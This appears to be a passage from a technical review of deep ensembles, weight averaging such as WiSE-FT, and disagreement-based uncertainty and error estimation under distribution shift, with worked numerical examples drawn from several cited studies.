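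Under some shifts, in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy do not follow such a line. Miller and colleagues tested tumour detectors on tissue from a new hospital, where those with 95% in-domain accuracy scored from about 50% to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can make the relation negative, so that models with higher in-domain accuracy do worse under shift.

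### Ensembles on the single-model line

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe and colleagues applied this test to ensembles. Their single models included 137 CIFAR-10 networks from Miller and colleagues and the 78 ImageNet networks from Taori and colleagues. They also trained ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, five times each, and built ensembles by averaging the predicted probabilities of four networks with the same architecture. The shifted data were CINIC10, corrupted images, and new versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets.

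The ensembles lay on the same line as the single networks. When Abe and colleagues fitted a separate line to each group, the coefficients differed by at most 1%. Ensembles also did no better under shift on cross-entropy or Brier score than single networks with the same in-domain result. The researchers measured calibration with a squared version of the expected calibration error (ECE), because ordinary in-domain ECE hardly predicted ECE under shift. On this measure, ensembles did no better than single networks that were equally well calibrated in-domain.

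Ensembles of four networks with different architectures but similar in-domain accuracy also showed no effective robustness. Neither did substitutes for ensembles that need less compute, such as dropout and BatchEnsemble.

These results are compatible with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that ensembles are better calibrated under corruption, because that study mostly compared an ensemble with a single network of the same architecture, which is usually worse in-domain too. Both findings hold if ensembling improves calibration both in-domain and under shift, and the improvement under shift is about what the in-domain improvement predicts.

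An ensemble and a larger network could be equally accurate but get different pictures right, so Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one larger network, a WideResNet-18-4. The two had nearly the same Brier scores, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on the newer CIFAR10.1. For each picture, the researchers calculated how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single ResNet-18. Across pictures, the two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR10.1.

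Some of this correlation arises because both improvements are measured from the same ResNet-18 score. Even if the three scores were unrelated and equally variable, the improvements would have a correlation of 0.5. The controls are better evidence, and they show that the improvements were about as similar as those of two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks. The ensemble did not seem to correct a distinct kind of mistake that a larger network does not.

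These shifts were again fairly mild, and the members of each ensemble had trained on the same dataset. Abe and colleagues also note that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always easy, and they still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve performance.

### Disagreement as a sign of ignorance

Researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the data, such as a picture too blurred for anyone to recognise. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data would reduce it. In an ensemble, researchers commonly treat the uncertainty in each member's own predictions as aleatoric and the disagreement between members as epistemic.

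Abe and colleagues measure the uncertainty of a prediction p as U(p) = 1 − Σ_c p(c)². For an ensemble that averages probabilities,

U(ensemble) = mean U of the members + variance between members.

Suppose one member gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5. The members' uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.34. The averaged prediction, 0.7 and 0.3, has an uncertainty of 0.42, which is 0.08 higher than that mean, and this difference is the variance.

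The ensemble's Brier score is better than its members' average by this same variance. If the first class is right, the members' scores average 0.26 and the ensemble's is 0.18, which is 0.08 lower. The paper's equation for this gain has the sign reversed. It subtracts the members' average from the ensemble's score, which gives −0.08 here, but a variance cannot be negative. The surrounding argument uses the correct direction.

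Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement in ensembles of five models measures unfamiliarity separately from the members' own uncertainty. If it did, disagreement would be higher on unfamiliar pictures even when the members were equally uncertain. Disagreement rose on shifted data, but for pictures on which the members were equally uncertain, it was nearly the same on the original and shifted data. Any remaining differences were a few percentage points or statistically insignificant.

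An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the variance is 0.01 on pictures that are easy for the members and 0.10 on hard ones, in both domains. If 80% of familiar pictures are easy, the average variance is 0.028. If only 50% of the new pictures are easy, it is 0.055. Disagreement nearly doubles only because hard pictures are more common.

Disagreement between members therefore revealed little about distribution shift beyond what each member's own uncertainty already showed. The usual division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts also looks doubtful, since the "aleatoric" part rises when the images are merely unfamiliar. Abe and colleagues show that the predictions of exact Bayesian inference, by contrast, do vary more on out-of-domain data, even after accounting for observation noise. They advise against treating ensemble members as samples from a true Bayesian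 posterior.

### Finding errors and missing them

Disagreement might help people find a classifier's mistakes, even if we can learn little about shift from it. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated reviewers who can check only 10% of an ensemble's decisions, for example when screening videos for fakes. They kept the decisions fixed and ranked them by the entropy of the averaged prediction and, separately, by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between members.

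Each member's logit in the simulation is the sum of a signal from the true class, an ambiguity that all members share, and the member's own noise. In the 40% of cases that represent shifted data, the standard deviation of this noise is one to six times as large as usual. The researchers tried ensembles of 3 to 50 members in 40 settings and repeated each setting 200 times.

In all 40 settings, ranking by disagreement found fewer errors than ranking by entropy, by 13 to 65 percentage points. Two cases with two classes show why:

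| Members' probabilities for the first class | Averaged probability | Entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.7 | 0.845 | 0.431 | 0.098 |

The first decision is no better than a coin toss, but the members agree on it, so ranking by disagreement puts it last. Ranking by entropy, which already includes disagreement as one of its two parts, puts it first.

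Adding members made disagreement less useful. When the noise was six times as large in the shifted cases, the shortfall grew from 13 points with 3 members to 57 points with 50. Averaging removes most of the members' own noise from a large ensemble, and the remaining errors come mainly from the shared ambiguity, which doesn't make members disagree. With 3 members, the variance of the averaged logit around its signal is 0.28 in ordinary cases and 1.33 in shifted ones. With 50 members, the variances fall to 0.25 and 0.31, so knowing that a case is shifted barely helps predict whether the ensemble is wrong.

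Bernardino and Aparicio also prove that, for a given averaged logit, the error probabilities in the two kinds of case differ by at most a constant divided by the number of members. They prove this for averaged logits, as in an ensemble of averages, but their simulations average probabilities. They did not test trained networks, which can share errors in more complicated ways.

An ensemble's members may also agree because of how they process the data. Graph neural networks make predictions about linked items, such as roads or the atoms in a molecule, by repeatedly combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets.

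The study measured how much more probability an ensemble gives to the right answers than a single network does. Typical gains in earlier image-recognition studies were about 20%. For graphs, the gain was below 1% in classification and usually about 5% in regression, with a maximum of about 14%. Ensembles of ten gave nearly the same results. Under covariate shift, where errors grew, the gain stayed below 3%.

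On one dataset of road speeds, the ensemble had a loss of 2.39, which was better than a single network (2.51) but worse than a baseline that predicts the same distribution for every road (1.37). The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the baseline but was far too confident. A Gaussian process, which becomes less certain further from the labelled roads, had a loss of 0.98.

On two of three other regression datasets, Vieira and colleagues got almost all of the ensemble's gain by combining its average prediction with the uncertainty estimate of one randomly chosen member. The ensemble improved the predictions but added little information about how reliable they were.

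The members made nearly the same predictions despite having different weights. Averaging their weights generally gave a worse network than a single member, as expected for networks trained from scratch. Vieira and colleagues attribute the similar predictions to smoothing, because a network whose predictions must match the known labels and can change only slightly between neighbours has few possible predictions for the other points.

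If three points lie in a row with labels 0 and 2 at the ends, and a network predicts m for the middle point, the sum of squared changes along the row is m² + (2 − m)². This is lowest at m = 1, where it equals 2. If smoothing keeps the average of this sum over many training runs at or below 2.5, the variance of m across runs cannot exceed 0.25, whatever the middle point's true value is. The general bound has the same form, and allows more disagreement where points are poorly connected to labelled ones. Agreement between such networks may therefore result from the smoothing they share rather than from correct predictions.

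### Estimating error without labels

The rate at which two networks disagree can sometimes be used to estimate their error rate, though it doesn't show which predictions are wrong. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same pictures with different random seeds. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of new pictures could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of street-number photographs, the error rate was typically 1.0 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

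Jiang and colleagues explain this by calibration. Suppose 80% of training runs label each picture in some group "dog" and 20% label it "horse". Two random runs disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of these pictures. If the vote shares are calibrated, 80% of the pictures show dogs and 20% show horses. A random run then mistakes a dog for a horse on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the pictures and a horse for a dog on another 16%, so its error rate is also 32%.

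Suppose that in a new domain, only half of the pictures with these vote shares show dogs. The runs still disagree on 32%, but a random run is wrong on 50%. Kirsch and Gal (2022) raise this objection in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. They found that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when one most needs the estimate. Checking the calibration on a new dataset would require labels, which the method was meant to do without.

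D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50s had a disagreement rate close to their error rate on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet they were wrong on 74% of pictures and disagreed on only 51%.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the method on PACS, fine-tuning pre-trained networks on one style and testing them on all four. Disagreement roughly matched error in all but three combinations, which could not have been identified without labels: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches and sketches to photographs.

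Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate accuracy without requiring calibration. They plotted how often pairs of networks agreed in-domain against how often they agreed on shifted data. When individual networks' accuracies in-domain and on shifted data fell along a line, the agreement rates did too, and the two lines nearly coincided. Researchers can therefore fit the agreement line using unlabelled images and use it to predict a network's accuracy on shifted data.

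For ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. Based on this line, a network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet should score 66.0% on ImageNetV2, two points above the 64.0% that the accuracy line gives. Baek and colleagues report an average estimation error of at most two points on datasets where agreement follows a line.

Researchers can also tell that the method is likely to fail when agreement doesn't follow a line, as on the tumour images, where accuracy didn't either. The pattern seems specific to neural networks, since the accuracy and agreement lines had different slopes for random forests and other older methods. The method also requires unlabelled pictures from the new domain, so it can't be used in domain generalisation before they arrive.

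Another approach looks for the greatest possible disagreement. Marchant and colleagues describe how earlier researchers bounded a network's error on new data using the disagreement discrepancy, which is how much more a second model disagrees with the network on new data than on familiar data. If the second model were always right, its disagreement with the network would equal the network's error in each domain, so the discrepancy would equal the increase in error. If the network is wrong on 5% of familiar data and no possible second model has a discrepancy above 20 points, the network's error on the new data is at most 25%. But the estimate may be too low if training fails to find the largest discrepancy, so the choice of surrogate loss matters.

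### Combining a fine-tuned network with its parent

Some combinations do rise above the line. Fine-tuning a CLIP model on ImageNet often lowers its accuracy on other kinds of picture, as in the experiments of Buades and Lisani. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, combined the fine-tuned network with the original, zero-shot one by averaging their weights:

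θ = (1 − α) · θ_zero-shot + α · θ_fine-tuned.

They call the method WiSE-FT and recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the new domain. The table gives their results for a large CLIP model (accuracies in %). The expected accuracies and effective robustness come from applying the ImageNetV2 line above to their figures. The last column is the average over ImageNetV2 and four other shifted datasets, which include sketches and other renditions.

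| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Expected on ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness (points) | Five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 64.7 | 5.8 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 77.3 | 2.2 | 76.9 |

The combined network is more accurate than both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned network on ImageNet and on the shifted data. It gains 0.6 points over the fine-tuned network on ImageNet and 8.3 points under shift. But its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is lower than the zero-shot network's. The zero-shot network was well above the line, fine-tuning brought it down almost to the line, and averaging recovered part of the difference while keeping the higher accuracy.

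This is the main difference from the ensembles that Abe and colleagues tested, whose members all already lay on the line. The two CLIP networks were also trained on different data, one only on captioned web images and the other on ImageNet as well.

Wortsman and colleagues report that WiSE-FT gained 2 to 15 points on four of the shifts. They compare this with an earlier result, in which ensembles of networks pre-trained on different datasets beat an ensemble of 15 networks trained on the same data by only 0.8 to 1.6 points. The comparison favours WiSE-FT because its gains are measured against a single fine-tuned network that had lost accuracy under shift. WiSE-FT's gain over the zero-shot model was 9.0 points on ImageNetV2 but 0.4 to 3.8 points on the other four datasets.

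Wortsman and colleagues studied why the combination works in a simpler version that fine-tunes only the last layer, where averaging weights is the same as averaging logits. The fine-tuned classifier had larger margins between its top two classes on ImageNet, while the zero-shot one had larger margins under shift. When the two disagreed, the combined prediction therefore matched the zero-shot model's more often on four of the five shifted datasets.

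### Different misleading cues

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, found that WiSE-FT was often right on images that both of the models it averages got wrong. They attribute this to the two models relying on different misleading cues.

In their example, dogs in the training pictures are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One network uses the animal's shape and the background, and the other uses its shape and fur. Now both see a brown dog on grass:

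| Network | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both networks are wrong, but they make different mistakes and agree on the evidence for "dog", so their average is right. If both had used the background, they would both have answered "cow" and averaging would have changed nothing.

Lin and colleagues turned this into a model with three classes. Each network learns two reliable features and three misleading ones, with no overlap between the networks. In the new domain, each misleading feature has a probability p of losing its link to the class and pointing to a class at random. For p = 0.9, an ensemble that averages the two networks' logits is right 97.3% of the time. A single network is right 86.5% of the time if ties count as half right, the convention that reproduces the paper's formula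 for the ensemble. The paper's formula for a single network gives 91.9%, which does not fit that convention. The ensemble is more accurate than either figure because at least five of its six misleading features must point to the same wrong class to outweigh the four reliable ones, while four can only tie.

The theory has an exception when one network is much weaker than the other, for example because it has learned no reliable features. The ensemble can then be worse than the better network alone.

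It also suggests why averaging weights sometimes beats averaging predictions, which Ramé and colleagues had left unexplained. In a two-layer model, weight averaging gives more influence to features that both networks have learned. One layer selects the feature and the next uses it, so a shared feature counts double in each layer and therefore four times in total, compared with twice when predictions are averaged. This helps if the shared features are reliable but can hurt if they are misleading.

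To test the theory, Lin and colleagues added 32 coloured patches to pictures of handwritten digits. In training, every patch's colour matched the digit, and in the new domain each match failed with probability p. Two networks that differed only in their initial weights relied on different patches. At p = 0.7, the networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and their ensemble scored 78.6%. At p = 0.9, the networks scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and the ensemble scored 29.3%. Ensembling helped little when there was only one misleading colour feature, as on Colored MNIST.

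This seems to conflict with the results of Abe and colleagues, because an ordinary ensemble helps under shift here even though, in theory, all the models are close to 100% accurate in-domain. However, the data are artificial and contain dozens of equally easy cues, so different networks can learn different ones. On natural pictures, networks with the same training data may rely on mostly the same cues. A larger network might also use more of the patches, but the experiment did not compare the ensemble with one.

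Even when the cues differ, an overconfident network can dominate the combination. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural pictures that another network had misclassified, the fine-tuned CLIP model had average confidence above 0.7 but only 37% accuracy. Lin and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by fine-tuning with label smoothing and blended pictures, then averaged the model's weights with the original's. For a smaller CLIP model, this gave a mean accuracy of 64.9% on five shifted datasets, compared with 63.0% for WiSE-FT. Dividing the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by a constant gave nearly the same improvement, so most of the gain probably came from balancing the two networks' confidence.

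### Averaged models and the line

It is less clear whether an ensemble of averages or a DiWA network would lie above the line. Abe and colleagues did not test ensembles with averaged weights. The DomainBed results for the two methods don't settle this either, because they are comparisons of accuracy on hidden domains, with no line fitted to single networks of varying in-domain accuracy.

Some earlier results suggest that moving averages stay on the line. In Arpit and colleagues' experiments, averaging also improved in-domain accuracy on PACS and OfficeHome. On the probit scale, the gains on hidden domains were only about half as large as the in-domain gains. The well-fitting lines that Baek and colleagues report have slopes between 0.76 and 0.95, which would predict larger gains on hidden domains. But the in-domain figures come from networks trained on all the domains, and the slopes for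 these two datasets are unknown.

The comparison of SWAD with CutMix on PACS suggests the opposite, since SWAD did better on the hidden domains at almost the same in-domain accuracy. But two methods are too few to establish a line relating in-domain accuracy to hidden-domain accuracy, and CutMix may have been below it.

Wortsman and colleagues provide the closest test. They fine-tuned a CLIP model with many different hyperparameters, and none of the networks matched WiSE-FT's best combinations of accuracy on ImageNet and under distribution shift. The only other method that matched them was an exponential moving average of the weights during fine-tuning. A moving average may thus keep some of a robust pretrained model's advantage, which would fit the large gains Teterwak and colleagues found for averaged CLIP networks. This would not imply that averaging makes an ordinary ImageNet network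 more robust, because such a network starts on the line and has no advantage to keep.

A direct test on DomainBed would need single networks whose in-domain accuracies range from low to very high. Networks trained with the same recipe have such similar validation accuracies that their ranking on the hidden domain is mostly noise, and a line fitted to their accuracies would mean little.
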